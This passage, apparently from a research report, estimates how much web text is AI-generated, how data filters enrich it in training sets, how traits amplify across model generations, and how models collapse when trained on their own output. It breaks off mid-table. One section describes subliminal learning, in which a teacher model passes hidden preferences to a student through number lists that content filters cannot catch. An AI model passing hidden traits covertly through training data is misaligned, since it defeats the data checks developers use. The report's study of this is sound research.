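Visokay and colleagues published the most thorough estimate in October 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from all 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. For each crawl, they sorted web domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. They drew up to 20,000 domains, including every domain in the small top tier, picked pages at random from each, and weighted the results to match the make-up of the whole crawl. A page was eligible if software could extract at least 500 characters of main text from it, roughly 80 English words.

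The study's best feature is how it measures specificity. Language models had written almost nothing on the web before 2022, so nearly every flag on a page from the 30 earlier crawls must be a false alarm. The researchers had set Open Pangram's cut-off to flag 1 per cent of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. False alarms clustered within domains, which suggests that page templates often trigger the detector. As a check, the team ran Pangram's newer commercial model on 20,100 of the pre-2022 pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

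Sensitivity is harder to measure. Nobody has a random sample of web pages known to be AI-generated, so the researchers had to use labelled test collections. Open Pangram detected 72 per cent of the fully AI-generated English texts in one large collection, but only 36 per cent of the non-English ones in another.

A single pair of error rates would therefore have been misleading. The team built a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows these ranges to the combinations that fit the data. The model estimates prevalence and the detectors' error rates together, with separate estimates by language, page length, PageRank tier and domain type. It also lets the error rates shift once, after the end of 2021, because both web writing and language models have changed since then.

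In August 2026, an estimated 23.6 per cent of eligible pages contained text that a language model had written or edited (95 per cent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). This share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The prevalence of AI-generated content grew fastest on the least central domains, mostly small businesses and personal sites, reaching 27.5 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most central. The two least central tiers held about 70 per cent of eligible pages and accounted for 79 per cent of the increase since December 2021. Differences in language, page length and domain type do not explain the pattern, because prevalence still ranged from 11.1 to 26.7 per cent after the researchers gave every tier the same mix. Prevalence was 32.8 per cent on English-only pages and 17.0 per cent on pages with no English.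 It was 29.5 per cent on .com domains and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov.

The narrow interval makes the headline figure look more certain than it is. The researchers refitted the model in many ways, and the estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 per cent when they let the error rates change once. It rose to 27.7 per cent when they held the rates fixed, although that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let specificity drift from crawl to crawl, and the final figure ranged from 9 to 22 per cent. The estimates vary because a yearly rise in flagged pages could mean either that more pages are AI-generated or that the detector is wrongly flagging more human ones. Recent crawls contain no pages of known authorship, so the researchers cannot tell which.

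Binoculars, the second detector, did little to help with this, so the 24 per cent figure rests mostly on Open Pangram. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, whereas in the test collections it had caught 34 to 73 per cent of texts with AI involvement. He and Govindan's experience with new models suggests one possible reason. Another may be that many of the pages were edited, and Binoculars is poor at spotting edited text.

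### One page in ten, and a third of the new ones

The figure of 10 per cent comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026). They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, ran the text through Open Pangram, and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. About 1 per cent of pages reached that score before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 10 per cent did in July 2026. The unrounded July figure was 9.6 per cent, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026).

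The study does not correct for detector error. With 9.6 per cent flagged, a specificity of 0.99 and the sensitivity of 0.72 that Visokay and colleagues measured, the formula gives a corrected estimate of about 12 per cent. This is rough because they used a different cut-off.

The Pew Research Center checked the detector it used against Pangram's commercial model on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed 96 per cent of the time. Much of this agreement is expected by chance, because most pages are human-written and any two detectors that flag few pages will usually agree. The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, of 0.61. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90 per cent of pages.

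Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35 per cent showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl have a date in their code, so this figure comes from at most about 1,500 pages. The Pew Research Center acknowledges that pages with dates are not a random sample.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same percentage with a different method. They sampled web addresses that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and retrieved the oldest copy of each. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each. The detector classified about 35 per cent of new websites from the first half of 2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

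They also tested six common beliefs about how this text is changing the web, by checking whether a property of each month's pages moved with that month's share of AI-generated text. The data supported two of them. Pages became more alike in meaning as the AI share rose (a correlation of 0.47), and their tone became more positive (0.56). AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another than human pages were, although both groups scored very low on a scale where identical texts score 1 (0.070 and 0.053). The AI-generated or AI-assisted pages' average score for positive sentiment was about double that of human pages.

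Dolezal and colleagues found no significant association between AI-generated text and factual errors, uniformity of style, the number of outbound links or the density of information. Most of the American adults they surveyed expected all four to get worse, and 83 per cent believed individual writing styles were disappearing.

The evidence on accuracy is thin. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, 50 people checked claims from five articles each, so the test covered roughly 250 websites. It counted only claims that outside sources clearly refuted, which left out vague or uncheckable statements. With only 33 monthly data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. (The correlation for style was 0.24.) The positive findings have a weakness too, because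 the AI share rose almost throughout the period and anything else that rose steadily over those years would correlate with it.

He and Govindan use a narrower measure, counting only sites that consist mostly of machine-written prose with little human input. They exclude human writing that a model has polished. Of 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl, 7.3 per cent qualified. The share rose from 2.0 per cent of sites from which Common Crawl first saved a page in late 2022 to 25.0 per cent of those first saved in the first half of 2025. It was 20.9 per cent for January to July 2026, though that group contained only 2,839 sites. The researchers suspect that the dip after early 2025 reflects newer models whose text the Binoculars detector misses, so they treat their figures as lower bounds.

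Some older sites seem to have switched to machine-written text. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites with enough dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, and the later pages scored distinctly more machine-like on 14 per cent of them. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1 per cent of sites showed the same pattern.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Detector | Corrected for error | Result |
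|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages with English | Yes | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | Both | Yes | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | No | 35% |
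| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025, with a paragraph of at least 100 words | Pangram v3 | No | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January to July 2026, with at least 15 pages of prose | Binoculars | No | 21%, mostly machine-written |

The biggest difference is whether a figure covers everything online, including pages from 2009 that no language model could have written, or only recently published pages. Pew's 10 per cent is for pages of any age, and its 35 per cent is for pages published since late 2022. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the crawl are newer than ChatGPT.

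The difference between stock and flow cannot explain the gap between Pew's 10 per cent and Visokay and colleagues' 24 per cent, since both figures describe a stock. Accounting for language widens the gap, because Pew counted only English pages, on which AI-generated text is more common. The fairer comparison is with Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages, which is 33 per cent, or about 28 per cent if pages mixing English with another language are included.

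The eligibility requirement explains part of the gap. Across all the crawls, only 58 per cent of the pages Common Crawl saved had the 500 characters of main text that Visokay and colleagues required. Login screens, menus and very short pages made up much of the rest. If none of the excluded pages contained AI-generated text, an AI-generated share of 28 per cent among eligible English pages would equal about 16 per cent of all English pages.

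Visokay and colleagues also compare their estimate with Pew's. They estimate that their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages. Pew's 10 per cent falls below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. The choice of cut-off may explain some of the remaining difference. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pre-ChatGPT pages at Pew's cut-off. At the cut-off used by Visokay and colleagues, it flagged 4.5 per cent of pre-ChatGPT pages that were only in English and far more of the mixed-language ones. Their 13 to 19 per cent counts flagged pages, so it probably includes more false alarms than Pew's 10 per cent. Neither team reports scoring the same set of pages at both cut-offs, which would test this explanation.

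The estimate of 33 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the age of the pages. Pew's two figures imply that only a quarter of English pages are newer than ChatGPT, so new pages alone could not account for the estimate even if AI had written all of them. It would require a much younger set of pages, or many old pages rewritten with AI. Pages with 500 characters of main text may be younger than the rest, and undated pages may differ from dated ones, but neither study shows this.

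The pace of growth is puzzling too. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that nearly half of new English-language articles were primarily AI-generated and that this share was roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. If new pages replace a fraction *r* of the stock each year, and a share *F* of them is AI-generated, the prevalence *P* rises by about *r*(*F* − *P*) a year. With a constant *F*, growth should slow as *P* approaches *F*, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. English-only prevalence rose from about 16 to 33 per cent between January 2025 and August 2026, or 10.8 points a year. With *F* at 50 per cent, new pages would have to replace about 40 per cent of the stock every year to produce that rise, whereas a half-life of five years, in line with the link studies, gives a replacement rate of about 14 per cent in a stock of constant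 size.

Several things could explain this discrepancy. Common Crawl may over-represent new pages, or the AI-generated share may still be rising among ordinary new pages even though it has levelled off among articles. The detector may also now flag human writing more often, perhaps because people have started to write more like chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues report that em dashes are about twice as frequent on recently published pages as they were in 2023, though AI-generated pages could account for all of that increase.

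All these studies found a steep rise from almost nothing in 2022, in two different archives and with both kinds of detector, so the rise is hard to doubt. The share of pages that are AI-generated is much less certain. Three of the four teams relied mainly on Pangram's products, and when Visokay and colleagues compared the open and commercial versions, the two tended to miss the same texts. The match between Pew's 35 per cent and Dolezal and colleagues' figure is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, especially as one figure pools pages from more than three years and the other describes a few months of 2025. For English pages as a whole, estimates from a tenth to a third are defensible, depending on which pages are counted.

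### From pages to tokens

Models train on tokens, and the AI-generated share of pages can differ greatly from the AI-generated share of tokens. If 24 of 100 pages are AI-generated and have 500 words each, while the human-written pages have 1,500 each, the AI-generated pages contain 9.5 per cent of the words. If the lengths are reversed, they contain 49 per cent.

Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated text on 30.2 per cent of pages with 300 words or more, and on 15.2 per cent of pages with fewer than 150. Long pages hold most of the words on the web. If AI-generated and human pages within each length band are equally long, about 28 per cent of the words in the August 2026 crawl were on pages with AI-generated text, compared with 24 per cent of the pages. Part of the difference between long and short pages may be an artefact, because the estimates rely on the detectors being equally sensitive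 at all lengths, and short texts are generally harder to classify.

A page that counts as AI-generated may contain a lot of human writing. Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the test documents in which a model had produced less than a quarter of the tokens. Nobody has measured the model's average share of the text on flagged web pages, but if it were three-quarters, roughly as in the co-written test texts, the 28 per cent of words attributed to AI would fall to 21 per cent.

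All these percentages also describe a crawl before developers filter it and add other material, such as books and synthetic data. Filters may remove AI-generated pages at a different rate from human-written ones.

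## Accumulation: from the web into training sets, and from one model to the next

Toxicologists distinguish two ways a substance builds up. In bioaccumulation, an organism takes up the substance faster than it loses it. In biomagnification, the concentration rises at each step of a food chain. A substance can do one strongly and the other weakly. For example, the plastics chemical BCPS builds up little in fish but more in the seals that eat them.

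Each has a counterpart in text. AI-generated text may make up a larger share of a training set than of the crawl it came from, and a trait may be stronger in a new model than in the model whose output it was trained on. The two ratios below, which are new to this report, measure these effects.

### Two ratios

The enrichment ratio, *E*, is the share of AI-generated text in a training set divided by its share in the crawl. In a hypothetical crawl, 20 per cent of tokens are AI-generated, and filters keep 15 per cent of the AI-generated tokens and 10 per cent of the human ones. Of every 1,000 tokens crawled, 30 AI-generated and 80 human ones remain. The training set is 27 per cent AI-generated, and *E* is 1.36. If the filters kept only 5 per cent of the AI-generated tokens, the share would be 11 per cent and *E* would be 0.56.

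*E* also depends on prevalence. If 60 per cent of the crawl were AI-generated, the first set of filters would produce a training set that was 69 per cent AI-generated, and *E* would fall to 1.15. The effect on the odds is steadier:

AI-generated : human in the training set = AI-generated : human in the crawl × (*r*<sub>AI</sub> / *r*<sub>human</sub>)

Here *r* is the fraction of each kind of text that survives. In the first example, the last term is 1.5 at any prevalence. If there are several stages, their terms multiply, so a stage favours AI-generated text if its term is above 1 and removes it if below 1.

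The amplification factor, *A*, is the strength of a trait in a new model divided by its strength in the model whose output it learned from. In another invented example, if a model writes "moreover" twice in every 1,000 words and its successor writes it three times, *A* is 1.5. If the factor held for five generations, the rate would reach 15 per 1,000. With a factor of 0.8, it would fall to 0.7 over the same period.

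### What each stage does to AI-generated text

**Crawling** determines the share that the other stages start from. A developer could lower this share by keeping only the best-connected sites, which would give an *E* of 0.49, counted in pages, in Visokay and colleagues' data. But these sites hold only 2.7 per cent of eligible pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that the usual quality filters use only a page's text, not its place in the link network, and that earlier work found link centrality by itself a poor way to choose training data.

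Quality filtering used to work against machine-written text. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) reported that programs built to detect GPT-2 output also identified bad web pages better than trained spam classifiers did. Text that looked machine-written was usually incoherent.

Filters still remove most crude machine text. Nepenthes is a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. It uses a Markov chain, which picks each word according to the few words before it, so its output is not AI-generated text in the sense used here. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) put archived maze pages through a reproduction of the filters behind the FineWeb dataset, and 3.0 per cent survived. When Yu and colleagues applied FineWeb's rules to ordinary pages, about 29 per cent of the tokens survived. The first figure counts pages and the second counts tokens, but together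 they suggest that nonsense gets through at roughly a tenth of the normal rate. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports a maze page in FineWeb itself, containing the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language check had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

Fluent text passes such filters easily. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb discards a page if at most 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67 per cent are shorter than 30 characters.

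Many developers now add a small classifier that scores each page for quality, and some of these classifiers were trained on text or ratings from language models. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that the DCLM dataset kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the DCLM classifier's examples of good text were synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how, for FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated pages for educational value from 0 to 5 and a smaller classifier learned to reproduce its ratings. Pages rated 3 or higher made up 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 per cent.

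*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. In the study, a language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information in them. All three filters tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by about 0.4. At the usual cut-off of 3, between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages changed from rejected to accepted.

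FineWeb-Edu normally accepts about 9 per cent of text, so an extra 6 percentage points would mean that rewritten text passes the filter at about 1.7 times the usual rate. If 24 per cent of a crawl were AI-generated, filtering at those rates would raise the share to 35 per cent in the training set, for an *E* of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the 9 per cent rate is for tokens rather than pages, and ordinary AI-generated pages are not careful rewrites of human ones. The experiment also changed the author and the style together, so a person who rewrote the pages in the style of an encyclopedia might have raised the scores just as much.

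Variety also affects how well text survives filtering and deduplication. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that language models wrote for the same videos. They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, then filtered and deduplicated them using methods modelled on two industrial pipelines. Human comments and comments from a mix of models, each assigned an aspect of the video to write about, survived best. Comments from a single model did worse. So one model's repetitive output may have an *E* below 1 while the combined output of many models has an *E* near 1, though joined comments are an unusual substitute for web pages.

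*Gaperon* describes an experiment that, with one change, could settle the question. The researchers inserted questions from standard AI tests into a web corpus and had four filters rank every document. DCLM's filter ranked them so high that keeping only the top 5 per cent of documents would make the questions about 20 times as common, the maximum possible for a cut of that size. Repeating the experiment with AI-generated pages in place of the test questions would directly measure a filter's contribution to *E*.

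**Deduplication** can lower or raise the share of AI-generated text in a training set. It lowers the share when it removes pages that a content farm has copied from one template, and raises it when it removes reprints of human writing but leaves most AI paraphrases of the same text. Stricter software that compares meanings would catch some of those paraphrases, but probably few AI-generated pages overall, because Dolezal and colleagues found them only slightly more similar to each other than human-written pages are.

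**Model-based rewriting** always raises the AI-generated share, because it turns human pages into AI-generated text. In a hypothetical crawl that is one-fifth AI-generated, rewriting a quarter of the human pages doubles the share to 40 per cent. Yu and colleagues' ReScraper limits this effect by rewriting only pages that it would otherwise discard. A developer who reports *E* should give it with and without such rewriting, because the synthetic data would otherwise obscure the filters' effect on web text.

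### The missing measurement

No leading lab appears to publish the share of AI-generated text in its training sets, so outsiders cannot calculate *E* for any current model. The evidence above suggests *E* is well below 1 for gibberish and plausibly above 1 for fluent, explanatory prose under filters like FineWeb-Edu's, but it does not give an overall figure.

Anyone could estimate *E* for an open dataset such as FineWeb by running the same detector on a sample of the crawl and a sample of the finished dataset, then correcting for the detector's errors before taking the ratio. If the true share of AI-generated text rose from 10 to 20 per cent, *E* would be 2. Without the correction, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.955 would flag 11.25 per cent of the first sample and 18 per cent of the second, a ratio of only 1.6. Filtering also changes the kind of text being tested,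 so the detector's error rates would have to be measured separately on each sample.

### Gender bias in biographies

Researchers have measured amplification more directly, by training models on model output and testing the result. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did this for gender stereotypes about work. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly across 28 professions. The model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, writing about half of each text on average. The researchers trained the model on the completed biographies, discarded them, and had the updated model write a new set. They did this five times.

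To measure bias, the researchers showed the model a real biography and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, they calculated the gap between the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies, then combined the gaps using the root mean square, a kind of average. This combined gap was 13.2 percentage points after training on human text and 19.4 after five rounds of training on the model's own text, an overall amplification factor of 1.47. When the researchers kept training on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2.

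The result depends on how the model produces its text. In a second version, the model wrote each biography from scratch after seeing three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but fell back to 13.5 after five, 1.02 times its starting value. By then the model's accuracy at the task had dropped from 80 to 72 per cent, and its score on a four-choice test of general knowledge was no better than guessing. Its bias may have shrunk only because the model had become worse overall.

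Proskurina and colleagues also ran both versions with training restarted from an earlier checkpoint each round, so that only the text passed from one round to the next. This is closer to how developers build new models. The factors were 1.36 and 1.43, so the text alone can strengthen the bias.

In every version, the gap rose by 20 to 33 per cent in the first round and then moved erratically, so a steady growth rate would describe none of these runs well. The paper gives no error bars. The gap is also an average across professions, which differed widely. In the first version, the gap for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, while the gap for pastors stayed close to 44. For interior designers, it rose from 30 to 49 and then fell to 21.

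Whether a model's bias appears to rise or fall can depend on the test. The same model's bias doubled on SoFA, which measures how far a model's probabilities for stereotyped sentences depend on gendered words. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences, it fell from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent.

### Connectives and questions

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, ran a similar loop to study style. Liu used five models, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). In each of ten rounds, each model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and was then trained on them once. Liu added no human text and tracked 17 features of the writing.

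In GPT-2's output, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126 per cent more frequent, hedges such as "perhaps" 44 per cent and em dashes 29 per cent. Question marks fell by 92 per cent, and parentheses, passives and subjunctives by more than half. The sentences still looked more elaborate because they were longer and had more clauses.

Liu suggests that some features fade faster because they need several correct grammatical choices at once. A writer can add "however" to almost any sentence, but a question also requires a particular word order. If a model makes each choice correctly with probability *p*, a structure that needs *d* of them appears with a probability of roughly *p*<sup>*d*</sup>, and a shortfall in one round's text grows in the next. Across the five models, features that needed more choices did tend to fade faster (a rank correlation of 0.54), and the pattern disappeared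 when Liu trained on human text instead. But the number of choices accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in rank. Exclamation marks need no particular grammar, yet they fell by 99 per cent in GPT-2.

The losses are also much less consistent in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, connectives roughly doubled and passives halved, as in GPT-2, but question marks rose by 44 per cent. Parentheses rose by 723 per cent as the model's output came to resemble a web forum. In Pythia-2.8B, the simplest features grew by an average of 345 per cent, while those involving clause structure fell by only 3 per cent. The growth of connectives and hedges is therefore the firmer finding. The loss of complex syntax may be mostly a problem of small models, and all five models are tiny by current standards.

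### Hidden preferences

Bias and style are visible in the text a model learns from. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through text that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, say, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
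2. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now names cats far more often than before.

The effect is strong only when teacher and student start from the same base model. The teacher is the base model with a small internal shift, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting parameters can match those numbers most easily by shifting in the same direction, so it also acquires the fondness for cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost nothing about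 the animal. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so it learns little about them from the same numbers.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how strict this condition is. They trained many students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
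|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared base is not necessary, but without it the effect is usually small. The last column leaves out the students that learned nothing, so it overstates the typical effect. But one student with different starting parameters gained 61 points, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which preferences passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions, though web text covers an even broader range.

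Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they updated all of a student's parameters. Most of these experiments train only a small add-on, which requires less computation. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when updating all parameters, but in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on the prompt. When Nief and colleagues tested one student with the opening instruction used in its training, it named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers. Without that instruction, it named them in 13 per cent, compared with a normal rate of 9 per cent.

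Papers also disagree about whether paraphrasing destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that it does, whereas *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits survive faithful paraphrases. Both may be right about different kinds of data, since part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones with the same overall frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

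This channel is probably weak for text that a crawler collects by accident, because developers usually pretrain a new model from random starting parameters and the crawl mixes the output of many models with human writing. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on synthetic data from a closely related model. A filter for the unwanted trait would find nothing to remove, and the fine-tuned model may pick up other traits too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for similar animals, cities or colours also rose.

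### Which traits grow

The table gives overall amplification factors, calculated from the published before-and-after figures.

| Trait | Model | Rounds | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, completed biographies | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 1.47 | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Gender gap, biographies from scratch | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 1.02 | Proskurina and colleagues |
| Connectives | GPT-2 | 10 | 2.26 | Liu |
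| Connectives | Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 2.09 | Liu |
| Passive voice | GPT-2 | 10 | 0.45 | Liu |
| Passive voice | Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 0.50 | Liu |
| Question marks | GPT-2 | 10 | 0.08 | Liu |
| Question marks | Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 1.44 | Liu |

From one model to the next, connectives and hedges become more common and the passive voice less common. Questions and parentheses can increase or decrease, depending on the model. Gender bias usually grows, by an amount that depends on the test, the profession and how the model produced the text. Whether hidden preferences carry over depends mainly on whether the two models share a base. A single accumulation factor for "AI text" would average a trait that doubles with one that almost disappears, so it would not predict either.

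These experiments also overstate what happens on the web, because most of them train on little or nothing but model output. Let *q* be the AI-generated share of a training set, *s* the strength of a trait in the current generation of models, and *h* its strength in a model trained only on human writing. If the two kinds of text simply average out, which nobody has tested, the strength in the next generation is

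*s*<sub>next</sub> = *qAs* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

Let *q* be the AI-generated share of the training set, *A* the factor by which each generation amplifies a trait, and *h* the trait's human level. If *qA* is below 1, the trait settles at (1 − *q*)*h* / (1 − *qA*). It grows without limit only if *qA* is 1 or more, which in a training set that is 35 per cent AI-generated would require an *A* of about 2.9. The gender gap grew by a factor of at most 1.33 in its first round, and at that rate it would settle 22 per cent above the human level. Even the runaway growth of parentheses in Pythia-1.4B averaged only a factor of 1.23 a round.

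The margin is much thinner where language models write nearly everything, as they might on an obscure product or in a language with few writers online. If 95 per cent of the text on a subject is AI-generated, the threshold falls to about 1.05. The growth in GPT-2's connectives, by a factor of about 1.085 a round, would exceed it.

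## Model collapse: what repeated training on model output does

The fear behind model collapse is that repeated training on model output will eventually produce models that are unusable or that have lost whatever is uncommon in human writing. Either would be worse than overusing "moreover", which leaves a model usable. A statistical example that doesn't involve language shows how this could happen.

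### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². A statistician draws *n* heights at random and estimates the mean and variance from them. She then draws *n* new values from the estimated curve, throws the old ones away and estimates again. The estimated curve stands for a language model, and the values drawn from it for the model's output.

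The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the one that makes the observed values most probable, is their average squared distance from their own mean. It tends to come out slightly low, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average it is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance. Every round repeats the shortfall, so

expected variance after *t* rounds = σ₀² × ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*t*.

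With *n* = 100, an average of about 37 per cent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few chains that happen to stay wide raise this average. In the median chain, only about 13 per cent is left.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. Each new estimate misses the previous mean by a small random amount, and nothing pulls it back:

expected squared drift after *t* rounds = σ₀² × (1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*t*).

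After 100 rounds, the typical drift is 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The two expressions add up to σ₀², so the curves from many separate chains would together still cover the original range, although each curve would be narrow and off-centre.

Rare events are affected most. At the start, about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 per cent of its original level, a curve whose mean has not shifted produces a value above that same threshold about once in 2.8 million draws. The share of values within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68 to 90 per cent.

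A better estimator does not help much. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the shortfall on average, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain leaves 99 per cent of the variance.

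Facts and phrases are lost more abruptly. If a fact is expected to appear once in a model's output, there is a 37 per cent chance that it does not appear at all. A successor trained only on that output cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. If the fact is expected to appear ten times, the chance of losing it in one round is about 1 in 22,000.

This sampling effect is slow when there is plenty of data. With a million values per round, the bell curve loses only about 0.01 per cent of its expected variance in 100 rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about text in *Position*, which argues that the danger has been overstated. They calculate that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, the point at which only one outcome is left. The rarest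 facts would disappear long before that point.

Other errors do not shrink as the data grow. Shumailov and colleagues describe two of them: a model may be too simple to represent its data, and training may fail to find the best fit. Decoding, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities, can add a third. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) note that a low temperature setting, which favours probable tokens, removes rare events from the output. For a bell curve, sampling at temperature τ multiplies the variance by τ. At a temperature of 0.9, ten rounds leave 35 per cent of the variance, however many values the statistician draws.

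### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it write another, and so on for nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

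Each generation's score was its perplexity on human-written test articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real articles and 34 after. When later generations trained on no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly. The comparison is slightly confounded because the models that kept some original data also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

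Later models wrote more of the sequences that the original model was likely to produce, as the bell curve would suggest, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Perpendicular Revival architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition alone does not explain the damage, because penalising repeated phrases doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment.

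The study established that the effect occurs in a language model, but its set-up favoured a quick decline. OPT-125m is very small, and the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so probably cuts off rare ones, much as a low temperature does. The decline may also have had a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the study's 2023 version, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's.

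### When the random numbers repeat

A software setting may have caused some of the fastest declines in other experiments. Language models use random numbers to choose tokens, and a "seed" determines which numbers the software produces. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for running models. If one seed covers a whole batch of requests, every request gets the same random numbers at the same positions. Those numbers can favor the same token at, say, the third position in thousands of unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, the token is favored by a larger margin.

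Liu and Han separated the two conditions by training StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on its own text for three generations. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

| Same seed for all requests in a batch | Same seeds in every generation | Unique sequences at the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
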